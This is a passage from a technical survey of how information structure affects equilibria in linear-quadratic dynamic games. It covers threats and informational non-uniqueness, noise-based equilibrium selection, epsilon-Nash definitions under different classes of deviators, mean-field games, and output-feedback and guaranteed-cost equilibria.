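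If player 1 remembers $x_0$ but cannot see $x_1$, it has to plan ahead, and its cost is 0.188. If it sees $x_1$ and uses only that, as in the feedback equilibrium, its cost is 0.245. Seeing the state makes player 1 worse off because player 2 makes less effort when it knows that player 1 will make up half of any shortfall.

If player 1 both sees $x_1$ and remembers $x_0$, every row of the table is an equilibrium. Başar notes that player 1 can drive its cost towards zero by responding strongly enough to surprises, leaving player 2 to do almost all the work. But in the first row's equilibrium, player 1 is worse off than without memory. So whether the extra memory helps player 1 depends on which equilibrium the players are in.

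### Threats that player 1 would not want to carry out

Take $p=1$ and $x_0=1$, where player 2's equilibrium move is $-0.319$. Suppose player 2 moves by only $-\frac17$, as it would if $p$ were 0. The intermediate state is then 0.630 instead of 0.454. If player 1 chose its best response, $-0.315$, player 2's total cost would fall to 0.120, so player 2 would gain by deviating. But under the rule, player 1 moves by only $-0.124$, so the final state is 0.506 and player 2's cost is 0.277.

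This response also hurts player 1. Once player 2 has deviated, player 1's remaining cost is 0.272 if it follows the rule and 0.199 if it makes the best move, so it would do better to abandon the rule. The ordinary Nash condition allows such a rule because player 2 does not deviate in equilibrium, so player 1 never has to carry out the threat. The feedback Nash condition must hold from every time and state, which excludes the rule and leaves only $p=0$.

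Player 1 needs to remember $x_0$ to make the threat. If the start was 1, $x_1=0.630$ means that player 2 did too little, and player 1 should punish player 2. But with $p=1$, $x_1=0.630$ is also the expected state from a start of about 1.5, and in that case player 1 should move by $-\frac12x_1$. Player 1 cannot tell the two cases apart from $x_1$ alone.

Başar calls this multiplicity informational non-uniqueness. It can also arise when both players, rather than just one, have dynamic information. *Properties of Nash Solutions of a Two-Stage Nonzero-Sum Game* finds uncountably many equilibria in affine strategies (linear plus a constant) in a two-stage quadratic game of this kind. All of them give the same pair of costs if and only if the game is equivalent to a team problem, where the players share one cost, or to a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

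### How noise selects one equilibrium

Suppose a random disturbance $w$ is added to the state, so that $x_1=x_0+u_0+v+w$, and $w$ has full support, meaning that it can fall in any region of the state space with positive probability. Then any $x_1$ may occur even if nobody deviates, so player 1 would sometimes have to carry out its threat anyway, which would raise its expected cost. Its second move must therefore be optimal for almost every $x_1$, which again means $-\frac12x_1$.

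The argument works however small the disturbance is. Başar's general version adds disturbances that are independent over time, with mean zero and full support. Each equilibrium strategy then depends only on the current state, even if players remember the whole history. As the disturbance shrinks to zero, the equilibrium converges to just one of the noise-free game's many equilibria. In an LQ game with Gaussian noise, the strategies do not depend on the size of the noise.

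Full support matters because, if the disturbance always stayed within a narrow band, player 1 could still threaten harmful responses to states outside that band, and player 2 would have to avoid moves that might lead to them.

Noise also does not always remove the need for memory. Başar considers dynamics in which the next state depends on the last two states. Treating both states as one larger state puts the system in the usual form, but the noise then enters only part of that larger state. The noise still removes the informational non-uniqueness, but the remaining equilibrium strategies use the full history of the state.

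### When only some players observe the state

Some players may observe the state throughout while others commit to open-loop plans. In such an LQ game, the equilibrium is again unique if the noise has full support. Başar showed in 1975 that the open-loop players' actions are linear in the initial state, while the other players' actions are linear in both the current and initial states.

The observing players need the initial state to predict what the open-loop players will do. In the chain, for example, player 2 might commit to a plan before the first step while player 3 keeps observing. In the last step, player 3 moves halfway to the position player 2 will reach under that plan, so its action depends on $x_2$, $x_3$ and the planned move, which player 2 computed from the initial positions. Player 3 therefore needs player 1's initial position but no longer needs its current one.

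This equilibrium does not satisfy the feedback Nash condition, because player 2 would want to change its plan after a gust. The noise can remove threats based on redundant information, but an open-loop player still lacks the information it did not have before.

### Learning about an uncertain quantity

In the examples so far, learning about another player's moves hurt a player. A player may also learn about something nobody controls, such as market demand. Başar and Ho (1974), in *Informational Properties of the Nash Solutions of Two Stochastic Nonzero-Sum Games*, study two games of this kind. Each player gets a private noisy measurement of a random number and then acts once. Better information means that the measurement noise has a smaller variance.

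In their LQG game, $x$ is the random number, $u$ and $v$ are the players' actions, and the costs are

$$J_1=c_1(x+u+v)^2+d_1u^2,\qquad J_2=c_2(x+u+v)^2+d_2v^2 ,$$

with positive weights. Better information for either player lowers both players' expected costs. In the other game, two firms sell the same product at price $\alpha-\beta(q+r)$, where $q$ and $r$ are their outputs and $\alpha$ is random. Firm 1's profit is its revenue minus $k_1q^2$, and firm 2's is similar. Here better information raises the profit of the firm that has it and lowers the other firm's.

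In the table of extreme cases, $c_i$, $d_i$, $\beta$ and $k_i$ are 1, the random number has a variance of 1 in both games, and the mean of $x$ is 0. Profits are expected profits above what each firm earns when neither knows $\alpha$.

| Who knows the random number | Costs in the LQG game (players 1, 2) | Extra profits of the two firms (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Only player 1 or firm 1 | 0.50, 0.25 | 0.125, 0 |
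| Both | 0.22, 0.22 | 0.08, 0.08 |

In the LQG game both players want to cancel $x$, so anything that helps one do so also helps the other. The informed player gains less than the uninformed one because the effort adds to its own cost. If two players have the same cost weights, the one with better information has the higher cost, which Başar and Ho call the "odd couple" effect. The firms, by contrast, compete. When both know that demand is high, both produce more, which lowers the price each receives.

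An informed player would therefore want to share its knowledge in the first game, where sharing would reduce its cost from 0.50 to 0.22, but not in the second. *On Information Controls* (2026) analyses this kind of choice, with one informed player deciding how much to tell an opponent who cannot refuse the information. In some models, the informed player does best by sharing only part of what it knows.

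In both of Başar and Ho's games, better information helps the player that has it. The result assumes two players who each act once, a single Gaussian random number, independent measurement errors and quadratic objectives. It also assumes that each player knows how accurate the other's measurement is. Neither player's action affects what the other sees, so a player cannot exploit its opponent's reactions as player 1 did in the two-step game. Başar and Ho warn against generalising from such specific models and cite a 1973 example by Ho and Blau in which both players do better if both remain ignorant.

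### Zero-sum games

Two-player zero-sum games are an exception to much of this. Let player 1 minimise $J$ and player 2 maximise it. If the game has an equilibrium, its value is

$$\min_{\gamma_1\in\Gamma_1}\ \max_{\gamma_2\in\Gamma_2}\ J(\gamma_1,\gamma_2).$$

Giving player 1 more information enlarges $\Gamma_1$, and the minimum over a larger set cannot be higher. So if equilibria exist both before and after the change, more information cannot hurt player 1, even though player 2 knows about it and adapts. The reasoning for a lone decision-maker works here because the formula already accounts for the response by player 2 that is worst for player 1.

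Both players gain information when a game changes from open-loop to feedback. *More Information is Not Always Better* examines this change in zero-sum games with nonlinear dynamics and non-quadratic costs. Usually, only local equilibria, where no player gains by a small change, are feasible to compute in such games. The proof uses the constraint that the opponent's later actions follow its strategy, which distinguishes the feedback problem from the open-loop one. The multiplier on this constraint measures how much the player's cost would change if the opponent's action shifted slightly.

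In a zero-sum game this multiplier is zero. At the last step, the opponent has chosen its action so that a slight shift in it does not change the opponent's cost to first order. The player's cost is the negative of the opponent's, so it does not change either. The same reasoning, applied backwards from the last step, gives a zero multiplier at every step, so the feedback conditions reduce to the open-loop ones. In the two-step game with both players starting at 14, by contrast, player 1 wants player 2's second move to be larger than player 2 wants it to be, so the multiplier is not zero and player 1 has a reason to influence that move.

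For two players, a finite horizon, sufficiently smooth costs and no constraints except the dynamics, the paper proves that:

- the path of any local feedback equilibrium satisfies the first- and second-order necessary conditions for a local open-loop equilibrium;
- the path of any local open-loop equilibrium satisfies the first-order necessary conditions for a local feedback equilibrium;
- a local feedback equilibrium that meets the second-order sufficient conditions is also a local open-loop equilibrium.

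If the players' controls also have upper and lower limits, the first-order results still hold under strict complementarity. Strict complementarity means that a player whose control is at its limit would push it further if allowed, so a small change in the state does not move the control and the opponent cannot influence it.

These results apply only to the undisturbed path, so observing the state can still be useful after a disturbance. They also do not guarantee that every open-loop solution corresponds to a feedback equilibrium, because first-order conditions are not sufficient in general. Even in LQ zero-sum games, a unique feedback equilibrium does not imply a unique open-loop equilibrium, although the converse holds.

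Outside zero-sum games, the open-loop and feedback paths usually differ, with exceptions such as the chain. Reinganum (1982), in *A class of differential games...*, identifies further exceptions, in which the closed-loop equilibrium strategies depend only on time. Because players in these games don't react to the state, none can gain by changing what the others see.

### A player with less information than its opponent

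*Noncooperative Game in Multi-controller System under Delayed and Asymmetric Information* (Li, Qi and Ding, 2026) studies an LQG game in which both players' measurements arrive one step late. Player 1 receives only its own measurements, while player 2 receives its own as well as player 1's past measurements and controls. The paper compares this with a game in which both players receive everything, and concludes that the extra information lowers player 1's cost. In its numerical example, player 1's cost falls from 27.3 to 24.5 and player 2's from 28.6 to 25.2.

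This seems to contradict the examples in which observation hurt the observer, but the derivation makes three restrictive assumptions. It considers only strategies that are linear in the players' state estimates, and it treats the Riccati matrices in the two games as approximately equal. It also chooses the part of player 2's action that depends on shared information so as to minimise player 1's cost, whereas player 2 would minimise its own. This difference disappears if both players have the same cost. In the numerical example, the players have the same weights on the state and controls at every step before the end, so the example is close to a team problem, where one would expect better information to help both players.

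A small game with the same information structure shows that more information can hurt the player who receives it when the players have different costs. Two players control $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+v_t$ for two steps. Player 1's cost is $x_2^2+u_0^2+u_1^2$ and player 2's is $x_2^2+v_0^2+v_1^2$, so both want the state to reach zero, but each would prefer the other to apply the control. Suppose both know $x_0=1$. At the second step, player 2 knows both first moves, while player 1 knows only its own. If each player responds optimally to what it knows, the costs are about 0.112 for player 1 and 0.138 for player 2. If player 1 also learns player 2's first move, player 1's cost rises to 0.130 and player 2's falls to the same value.

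The extra information raises player 1's cost by 16 per cent because it lets player 2 leave some of the work to player 1. Without it, player 2 knows that player 1 will not make up for a small first move, so player 2 makes a larger one.

Uncertainty about the starting state has the opposite effect. Let $x_0$ have mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and suppose that player 2 learns its exact value before the second step while player 1's own measurement is too noisy to be useful. Player 1's expected cost is then $0.112+0.250\sigma^2$ with the poorer information and $0.130+0.222\sigma^2$ if player 1 learns everything player 2 knows. The richer information helps player 1 only if $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.8, because it includes the starting state, which is useful to player 1, and player 2's first move, which player 1 would be better off not seeing.

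## What it means to approximate an equilibrium with less information

When players cannot observe part of the state, they can look for an equilibrium of the game in which everyone has less information, or for strategies that stay close to the full-state equilibrium. Researchers call both results approximate equilibria, although the two can be very different. They also rest on different assumptions about what a player knows when it deviates.

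Let $\Gamma_i^{\text{lim}}$ be the strategies player $i$ can use with its limited information, and $\Gamma_i^{\text{full}}$ the strategies it could use if it saw the whole state. Every strategy in the first set is also in the second. Suppose each player uses a strategy $\gamma_i$ in $\Gamma_i^{\text{lim}}$, and let $J_i$ be its expected cost, averaged over what the players cannot see. If player $i$ may deviate to any strategy in a set $D_i$, the most it can save is

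$$\varepsilon_i=J_i(\gamma_i,\gamma_{-i})-\inf_{\gamma_i'\in D_i}J_i(\gamma_i',\gamma_{-i}).$$

The strategies are an epsilon-Nash equilibrium if no $\varepsilon_i$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. The smallest $\varepsilon$ that meets this condition depends on the deviations in $D_i$, so changing those deviations can change whether the same strategies qualify. The table lists the four main meanings of an approximate equilibrium.

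| Name | Condition |
|---|---|
| Limited-information equilibrium | No player can save anything by switching to another strategy in $\Gamma_i^{\text{lim}}$ |
| Epsilon-Nash against limited deviators | No player can save more than $\varepsilon$ by switching to another strategy in $\Gamma_i^{\text{lim}}$ |
| Epsilon-Nash against informed deviators | No player can save more than $\varepsilon$ by switching to any strategy in $\Gamma_i^{\text{full}}$ |
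| Close gains | Every gain is numerically close to the corresponding gain in the full-information equilibrium |

The first three conditions concern what players could save by deviating. The condition on gains only compares matrices.

### The chain when player 3 cannot see player 1

In the last step of the three-player chain, player 3's equilibrium strategy is $u_3=-\frac12x_3+\frac14x_2+\frac18x_1$. Suppose that player 3 cannot see $x_1$, which has mean zero and variance $v$ and is independent of $x_2$ and $x_3$. Player 3 then expects player 2 to move to $\frac12x_2$, and its best strategy is

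$$u_3=-\tfrac12x_3+\tfrac14x_2 .$$

Player 3's move now differs from its full-information move by $\frac18x_1$. Player 3's cost is quadratic in its own move with second derivative 2, so an error of $\delta$ raises that cost by $\delta^2$. The increase is therefore $x_1^2/64$, or $v/64$ on average. Player 3 does not affect the costs of players 1 and 2, so they have no reason to change their strategies.

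These strategies are a limited-information equilibrium because player 3 cannot do better without seeing $x_1$. They are also an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, with $\varepsilon=v/64$, when a deviating player can see the full state.

Dropping the term in $x_1$ is player 3's best response only because $x_1$ has mean zero and is independent of the other positions. If $x_1$ instead has mean $m$, player 3 should add the constant $m/8$. If player 3 omits the constant, it can save $m^2/64$ by switching to the best strategy that doesn't use $x_1$, or $(m^2+v)/64$ by switching to the best one that does, where $v$ is the variance of $x_1$. The table compares three cases in which player 3 uses the same strategy, without a constant.

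| Mean and variance of $x_1$ | Saving by a limited deviator | Saving by an informed deviator | Change in player 3's gain on $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| 0 and 64 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.266 | 0.125 |

The change in the gain is the same in every row, but the informed deviator's saving varies by a factor of 64. How much a gain error raises a player's cost depends on how large the unseen state is likely to be.

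The bound $v/64$ is also an average over $x_1$. Player 3 loses ¼ from the positions 4, 1 and 0, and loses 1 if a gust pushes player 1 to 8. No finite $\varepsilon$ bounds the loss for every possible $x_1$, so the strategies do not approximately satisfy the feedback Nash condition, which has to hold at every state. Many definitions are weaker. For example, *An $\alpha$-Potential Game Approach to $N$-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) defines both open-loop and closed-loop equilibria for a given initial state.

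### Which conditions imply which

An informed deviator can do everything a limited one can, so if no informed deviator can save more than $\varepsilon$, no limited one can either. A limited-information equilibrium is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium with $\varepsilon=0$ against limited deviators, but this does not bound what an informed deviator could save. In the chain, that saving is $v/64$, and $v$ can be arbitrarily large.

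The amount a player gains by deviating with extra information is the value of a secret sensor, because the other players' strategies stay fixed. A sensor that everyone knows about can make its owner worse off, as happens to player 2 in the earlier two-step game where both players start at 14.

The same game shows that an $\varepsilon$ of zero does not imply gains close to those of the feedback equilibrium. If both players follow their open-loop plans, neither could do better by observing the state, because the other's plan does not react to it. The plans are therefore an exact equilibrium from this starting state, even if a player who deviates can observe the state. But player 2's gains are zero under its plan and nonzero in the feedback equilibrium.

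### When close gains keep the loss small

Close gains do not guarantee a small $\varepsilon$ either. Suppose that all players in an LQ game use linear strategies, and let $\Delta_{i,t}$ be the difference between player $i$'s gains and those of its best full-information response to the others' actual strategies. Completing the square at each step gives player $i$'s loss:

$$\varepsilon_i=\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\Big[\big(\Delta_{i,t}x(t)\big)^\top\big(R_{ii}+B_i^\top Z_{i,t+1}B_i\big)\big(\Delta_{i,t}x(t)\big)\Big].$$

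Here $Z_{i,t+1}$ is the value matrix of that best response, and $x(t)$ is the state under the strategies the players actually use. The loss depends on the value matrices, the size of the state and the number of steps, as well as the gain errors. If several players have changed their strategies, player $i$'s best response usually differs from its old equilibrium strategy, so comparing its current gains with its old equilibrium gains does not give $\Delta_{i,t}$ exactly.

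In a long chain game, player 3's gain on $x_1$ is about 0.089. Suppose player 3 drops this term while random disturbances of variance $w$ affect player 1's position at every step. Player 1 keeps returning towards zero, so its position has a bounded variance of about $1.17w$. Player 3 then loses about $0.012w$ per step, which adds up to about $1.2w$ over 100 steps and $12w$ over 1,000. The total keeps growing with the number of steps, so for an unlimited horizon, a finite $\varepsilon$ has to refer to the average cost per step or to a discounted total.

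If the smaller gains no longer bring the state back to zero, the loss can grow much faster. Suppose two players share the state $x(t+1)=x(t)+u_1(t)+u_2(t)$, and player $i$ incurs a loss of $\frac12(0.01x^2+u_i^2)$ at every step over an infinite horizon. In the symmetric linear equilibrium, each player chooses a control of about $-0.055x$. The state then shrinks by 11 per cent per step, and each player's total loss from $x=10$ is 3.1.

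Now suppose both players ignore the state, so their gains are zero. Each gain has changed by less than half as much as player 3's did in the last step of the chain, but the state stays at 10 and each player incurs a cost of 0.5 at every step forever. Either player could reduce its total cost from infinity to 5.3 if it alone responded to the state, so these strategies are not an epsilon-Nash equilibrium for any finite $\varepsilon$. If the game ended after ten steps, deviating alone would reduce a player's total cost by only about 1.

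Liu and colleagues prove a result about close gains for strategies that depend on fewer players' states. At each backward step, they penalise gains on other players' states instead of solving $SP=Y$ exactly. With the same $S$ and $Y$, the root of the summed squared changes in the gains is at most

$$\frac{\text{sum of the penalty weights}}{\sigma_{\min}(S)^2},$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(S)$ is the smallest singular value of $S$. The bound is weak when $S$ is close to being non-invertible.

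A change at one step also alters $S$ and $Y$ at every earlier step. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the backward recursion for the value matrices is locally asymptotically stable, meaning that small errors die out. If the final value matrices are close enough to the steady state, a sufficiently small penalty keeps the value matrices of the sparse strategies within any chosen distance of that state in the long run. Conditions that guarantee this stability exist for a single player and for zero-sum games, but they are hard to obtain for other games. The theorem shows that the players' costs stay near their equilibrium costs, but it does not bound how much a player could save by deviating.

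When observations are noisy, a player may do better with a gain further from the full-information one. Suppose player 3 in the chain sees $x_1$ with an independent error of variance $s$. It loses $s/64$ on average if it applies the full-information gain of ⅛ to this reading, and $v/64$ if it ignores the reading (a gain of zero), so ignoring it is better whenever $s$ exceeds $v$.

### Why the class of deviators matters

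Games with many players are the clearest example of how the choice of deviators changes a result. Suppose $N$ players start at independent positions with mean zero and variance $v$, and each moves once. A player's cost is half the squared distance between its next position and the average next position of the others, plus half the square of its move. Each player sees only its own position.

A player expects the others' average to be zero, so it moves halfway to zero. This is an exact equilibrium for any number of players if deviators also see only their own positions. But a deviator who sees everyone's position can compute where the others' average will be, which saves it $v/16$ on average with two players and $v/1600$ with 101. The strategies are therefore only an approximate equilibrium when deviators see everyone, and the approximation improves as the group grows.

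Work on mean-field games, in which many players affect one another through a group average, includes both kinds of result. *Decentralized Strategies for Finite Population Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Games and Teams* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies players who try to track a function of the group average. Each player knows only its own initial state and the noise that has affected it. If certain Riccati equations have solutions, the paper's strategies are an exact Nash equilibrium for any finite number of identical players, as long as a player who deviates has the same limited information.

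They contrast this with the usual mean-field strategies, which also use only a player's own state. Those strategies are an approximate equilibrium against deviators who know every player's initial state and noise, with an error $\varepsilon$ that goes to zero as the population grows. The two sets of strategies differ slightly in a finite group, because the exact ones account for a player's own share in the average, but their feedback gains coincide in the limit of infinitely many players. An informed deviator would therefore not necessarily have less to gain against the exact strategies than against the approximate ones.

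Two papers from 2025 differ in the same way. Si and Shi (2025), in *Decentralized Strategies for Backward Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Games and Teams*, prove an exact equilibrium in games where the players' final states are given instead of their initial states. A player who deviates knows only the noise affecting its own state. Liang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Strategies for Linear Quadratic Mean Field Games*, let deviating players use global information and look for an equilibrium that becomes exact only as the number of players grows. They call a Nash equilibrium with only local information hard to attain, although all three also worked on the 2022 paper that derives one. The two positions are compatible because they assume that deviating players have different information.

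*General Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Stochastic Differential Game with Common Noise* (2025) also tests strategies based on local information against deviators with global information, but it includes in each player's local information a noise process that affects everyone. The term "own information" therefore does not have a fixed meaning either.

A deviator may also use memory. Suppose that $x_1$ is Gaussian and that player 3 in the chain receives two independent Gaussian readings of it before the last step, each with error variance $v$. If the player can use only the latest reading, its smallest expected loss relative to full information is $v/128$. A deviator who remembers both readings can reduce the loss to $v/192$. The memoryless strategy is therefore exact if deviators must also be memoryless, but not if they can remember both readings.

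*Partially Observed Mean Field Games Without Perfect Recall* (Zhang, Zhang and Yao, 2026) compares banks with and without memory in a model where banks lend to each other. A bank with memory combines all its past observations in a Kalman–Bucy filter, which continuously updates its estimate of the hidden state. Without memory, and when the variables are Gaussian, a bank's action is a linear function of its current observation plus a term that depends only on time. The two strategies belong to equilibria of different games.

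Some definitions restrict the form of a deviation as well as the information it can use. In *Output Feedback Guaranteed Cost Equilibrium in Networked Multi-Agent Linear-Quadratic Difference Games*, a player can deviate only by changing the fixed matrix that multiplies its current reading, and only if the whole system remains stable. The allowed deviations therefore depend on what the other players do. In the paper's alternative, a guaranteed-cost equilibrium, players keep their costs below set bounds instead of minimising them. *A maximum principle for Markov-modulated SDEs of mean-field type and mean-field game* (2014) proves an epsilon-Nash result against deviators who use their own information and whose actions change at most in proportion to changes in the state.

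Large deviations can be a problem for the proofs. In *Indefinite Linear-Quadratic Partially Observed Mean-Field Game* (2025), the error in approximating a deviator's cost may grow with the square of its control. The proof shows that, in a large enough population, very large controls raise the deviator's cost too much to be worthwhile. Cirant and Redaelli instead restrict deviators to a class of controls defined by two bounds, and the number of players needed to reach a given $\varepsilon$ depends on both.

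## Strategies that may read only part of the state

Player 3 could drop $x_1$ from its strategy without further adjustment because $x_1$ had mean zero and was independent of the positions it could see. When players follow one another, their positions are seldom independent. Suppose that $x_1$ is on average $c$ times $x_2$, and that $x_3$ carries no further information about it. Player 3 then expects player 2 to end the last step at $(\frac12+\frac c4)x_2$, and its best strategy is to go half the way there:

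$$u_3=-\tfrac12x_3+\Big(\tfrac14+\tfrac c8\Big)x_2 .$$

The number $c$ depends on where the players started and how they have moved since. Suppose players 1 and 2 start at $a_1$ and $a_2$ and take one step using the gains found earlier for the second-to-last step. They arrive at $x_1=0.4a_1$ and $x_2=0.4a_2+0.2a_1$, and player 3 joins them for the last step. The costs and dynamics are the same in every row of the table.

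| How players 1 and 2 started | $c$ | Player 3's best coefficient on $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 always at zero | 0 | 0.25 |
| Independently, with mean zero and equal variances | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| Always side by side | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Player 2 always at zero | 2 | 0.50 |

If player 3 knows the exact state, it can choose a coefficient that gives the full-information move. Before the last step, this coefficient is ¾ from positions 4, 1 and 0, and 1¼ from positions 8, 1 and 0, so no single coefficient is best from both sets of positions.

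Backward recursion finds the best action in each state separately. A player who reads only part of the state must take the same action in all states it cannot tell apart, so it has to weight those states by their probabilities. The probabilities depend on the strategies at earlier steps, which the recursion has not yet computed, and the best earlier strategies depend on the later ones. For games with noisy private measurements, *Multi-Robot Coordination via Stochastic Dynamic Games with Strategic Decentralized Sparse Estimation* (Qiu, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) defines equilibrium at each stage relative to the strategies used before it.

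An early move can also change what a player is able to read later. Suppose player 3 plays both steps and always starts at zero, while players 1 and 2 start at independent positions with mean zero. Player 3's best first move is $0.2a_2$. Before the last step its own position is therefore 0.2 times player 2's old position, and

$$x_1=2x_2-4x_3 .$$

Player 3 can now make the full-information move with the rule $u_3=\frac12x_2-x_3$, although it sees neither $x_1$ nor any past position. It can do so because its own position served as a memory, which it would not have had if it had stayed at zero in the first step.

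### The same difficulty with a single controller

This problem can arise even with a single controller. With full information, the linear-quadratic controller is best from every initial state. Geering and Başar (1985), in *Existence of Dominant Solutions in Linear Output Feedback*, call such a controller dominant and point out that a controller that uses only measurements generally is not.

Designers usually treat the initial state as random, with mean zero and covariance $X_0$, and minimise the expected cost. They must choose $X_0$ themselves, and most use the identity matrix. Another remedy is to minimise the largest relative increase in cost over the full-state optimum. An observer, which keeps a running estimate of the state, restores dominance only if its first estimate is exact.

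Engwerda and Weeren (2006), in *A Result on Output Feedback Linear Quadratic Control*, give an example in continuous time with one visible number $x_1$ and one hidden number $x_2$:

$$\dot x_1=-x_1+x_2+u,\qquad \dot x_2=-2x_2,\qquad J=\int_0^\infty (x_1^2+u^2)\,dt .$$

The hidden number decays by itself but pushes the visible one as it does so. With full information the best control is about $-0.41x_1-0.12x_2$. If the controller must use $u=fx_1$, the best $f$ depends on the start:

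- If $x_2$ starts at zero, the best $f$ is $-0.41$.
- If $x_1$ starts at zero and $x_2$ does not, it is $-0.62$, because $x_2$ pushes $x_1$ away from zero.
- If $x_2$ starts at $-2x_1$, it is $-0.16$, because $x_2$ brings $x_1$ back without much help.

Using $-0.62$ from the third start costs about 18 per cent more than using $-0.16$.

Engwerda and Weeren prove that, when the cost depends only on the measurements and the control, a single gain is optimal from every initial state if and only if the full-state optimum can be computed from the measurements alone. This condition often fails, for example for a vehicle that measures only its position but controls its acceleration. More generally, no gain is optimal from every initial state if the control has no immediate effect on the measurement, provided that the system can be stabilised, the measurements over time reveal the whole state, and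 every measurement carries a cost.

The discrete-time case is similar. Duan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization Landscape of Policy Gradient Methods for Discrete-time Static Output Feedback*, study rules of the form $u=-Ky$ with $y=Cx$. The gradient of the expected cost with respect to $K$ is

$$2E_K\,\Sigma_K\,C^\top ,$$

where $E_K$ measures how far the rule is from satisfying the full-state optimality condition, and $\Sigma_K$ adds up the expected products of the state variables over time. With full information, the gradient vanishes only if $E_K=0$, and that condition does not involve the starting distribution. With partial information the product can vanish even though $E_K$ does not, and then the solution depends on $\Sigma_K$ and hence on where the system starts.

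Computing the best restricted gain is also harder. The gains that stabilise the system may form several disconnected regions, each with its own local minima. Duan and colleagues prove that three gradient methods reach points where the gradient vanishes, but such a point need not be the best gain.

### Output-feedback Nash equilibrium

Roy and Reddy's *Output Feedback Guaranteed Cost Equilibrium in Networked Multi-Agent Linear-Quadratic Difference Games* covers the game version in discrete time with an infinite horizon. Player $i$ applies a fixed gain $F_i$ to its current reading $y_i=C_ix$. The player's cost depends only on its own readings, with weight $Q_i$, and its own control, with weight $R_i$. The gains $F_1,\dots,F_N$ are an output-feedback Nash equilibrium if they stabilise the system and no player can lower its cost by switching alone to another stabilising gain.

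Write $\bar A=A+\sum_jB_jF_jC_j$ for the matrix that takes the state to the next one, and $A_{-i}$ for the same sum without player $i$'s term. The equilibrium equations for each player are

$$Z_i=C_i^\top\big(Q_i+F_i^\top R_iF_i\big)C_i+\bar A^\top Z_i\bar A ,$$

$$F_iC_i=G_i,\qquad G_i=-\big(R_i+B_i^\top Z_iB_i\big)^{-1}B_i^\top Z_iA_{-i} .$$

The first equation gives the value matrix $Z_i$. The matrix $G_i$ in the second is player $i$'s best response to the other players' strategies if it could see the whole state. Player $i$ can carry out this response only if each row of $G_i$ is a combination of the rows of $C_i$, in other words only if $G_i$ lies in the row space of its measurements. Written as an equation, this structural condition is

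$$G_i\big(I-C_i^\top(C_iC_i^\top)^{-1}C_i\big)=0 .$$

The matrix in brackets picks out the part of the state that player $i$'s sensor does not measure, and the condition requires that the best response not depend on that part.

Any solution is therefore also a full-state feedback equilibrium in which no player needs the part of the state it cannot see. Even a player who saw the full state could not do better by deviating. This condition is much stronger than requiring each player's strategy to be the best of those it can use, which helps explain why few games have such an equilibrium.

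Player 3 in the chain fails the condition. It reads $x_2$ and $x_3$, so

$$C_3=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and every combination of these rows has a zero in the first place. Over a long horizon its full-state best response is

$$G_3=(0.089,\ 0.171,\ -0.618).$$

The entry 0.089 is its response to $x_1$, which it cannot see. Players 1 and 2 see everything their own best strategies need, so they have no reason to switch to strategies that would make this entry zero.

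A different sensor can cause the same failure for player 2. Suppose player 2 measures only its distance from player 1, $x_2-x_1$. Its cost depends on the state only through this distance, but its best response is $-0.618x_2+0.171x_1$, which is not a multiple of the distance. Player 2 also needs to know where zero is, because player 1 is moving toward it.

The condition holds if each player reads its own state and the states of all players it can reach by following the arrows of dependence described earlier. For instance, player 2 meets it without seeing player 3. Otherwise, it holds only if the relevant terms happen to cancel.

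Roy and Reddy test the condition on a network of three agents, converted from continuous time with a step of 0.1. Each agent has a symmetric three-by-three value matrix with six distinct entries. Eliminating the gains leaves 18 polynomial equations in 18 unknowns, and the structural condition also requires two particular entries to be zero. No solution of the equations meets this requirement. Any solution that did would still need a check that its gains stabilise the system, because the equations do not guarantee stability.

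Roy and Reddy are right to conclude only that it is unclear whether an equilibrium exists. They define an equilibrium for a given initial state, whereas Engwerda and Weeren, from whom they adapt the structural condition, require it to hold from every initial state. In the single-controller example, the condition fails, but each fixed initial state still has a best gain. The three-agent result therefore rules out an equilibrium that holds from every initial state, but not one that holds from a particular initial state.

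In *Soft-constrained output feedback guaranteed cost equilibria*, Roy and Reddy (2024) found the known existence conditions in continuous time too stringent even for low-dimensional games. Players who cooperate to minimise their total cost face a similar row-space condition, so conflict between the players is not the cause. *Guaranteed cost structured control in infinite-horizon linear-quadratic cooperative differential games* (2026) turns to cost guarantees for the cooperative case too.

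### Settling for a guaranteed cost

Roy and Reddy's substitute asks less of each player. The designer sets a cost threshold $\delta_i$ for every player, and a stabilising set of gains is a guaranteed-cost equilibrium if

$$J_i(F_1,\dots,F_N)<\delta_i\qquad\text{for every player } i .$$

They argue that a player whose cost is below its threshold is satisfied and has no reason to change its strategy. Every output-feedback Nash equilibrium is acceptable if the thresholds are slightly above its costs, and raising the thresholds never rules out a strategy that was already acceptable.

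To check a given set of gains from the starting state $x_0$, it is enough to find a positive definite matrix $W_i$ for each player with

$$\bar A^\top W_i\bar A-W_i+C_i^\top\big(Q_i+F_i^\top R_iF_i\big)C_i\prec0,\qquad x_0^\top W_ix_0<\delta_i ,$$

where $\prec0$ means negative definite. The first inequality ensures that $x^\top W_ix$ falls at every step by more than the player's cost in that step. The total cost therefore cannot exceed the initial value of $x^\top W_ix$, which the second inequality keeps below the threshold. (Roy and Reddy leave out the factor ½ in the costs.)

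With the gains fixed, both inequalities are linear in $W_i$, and standard software can solve them. Finding the gains is harder because the first inequality then contains products of $F_i$ and $W_i$. The algorithm has the players take turns:

1. Start from gains that stabilise the system, and hold all but player $i$'s fixed.
2. Eliminate $F_i$ from the inequality. This leaves one set of linear inequalities in $W_i$ and another in its inverse.
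3. Search for two matrices that satisfy these inequalities and are inverses of each other. This last requirement is not convex, so the algorithm relaxes it and solves a sequence of simpler problems.
4. If the search succeeds, compute a new $F_i$ from a linear inequality. Then move on to the next player.

The procedure stops when every player's cost is below its threshold, or when every player in turn fails to find a suitable gain. It may also cycle forever, and Roy and Reddy do not prove that it converges. They suggest starting with high thresholds and lowering them until the procedure no longer finds a solution.

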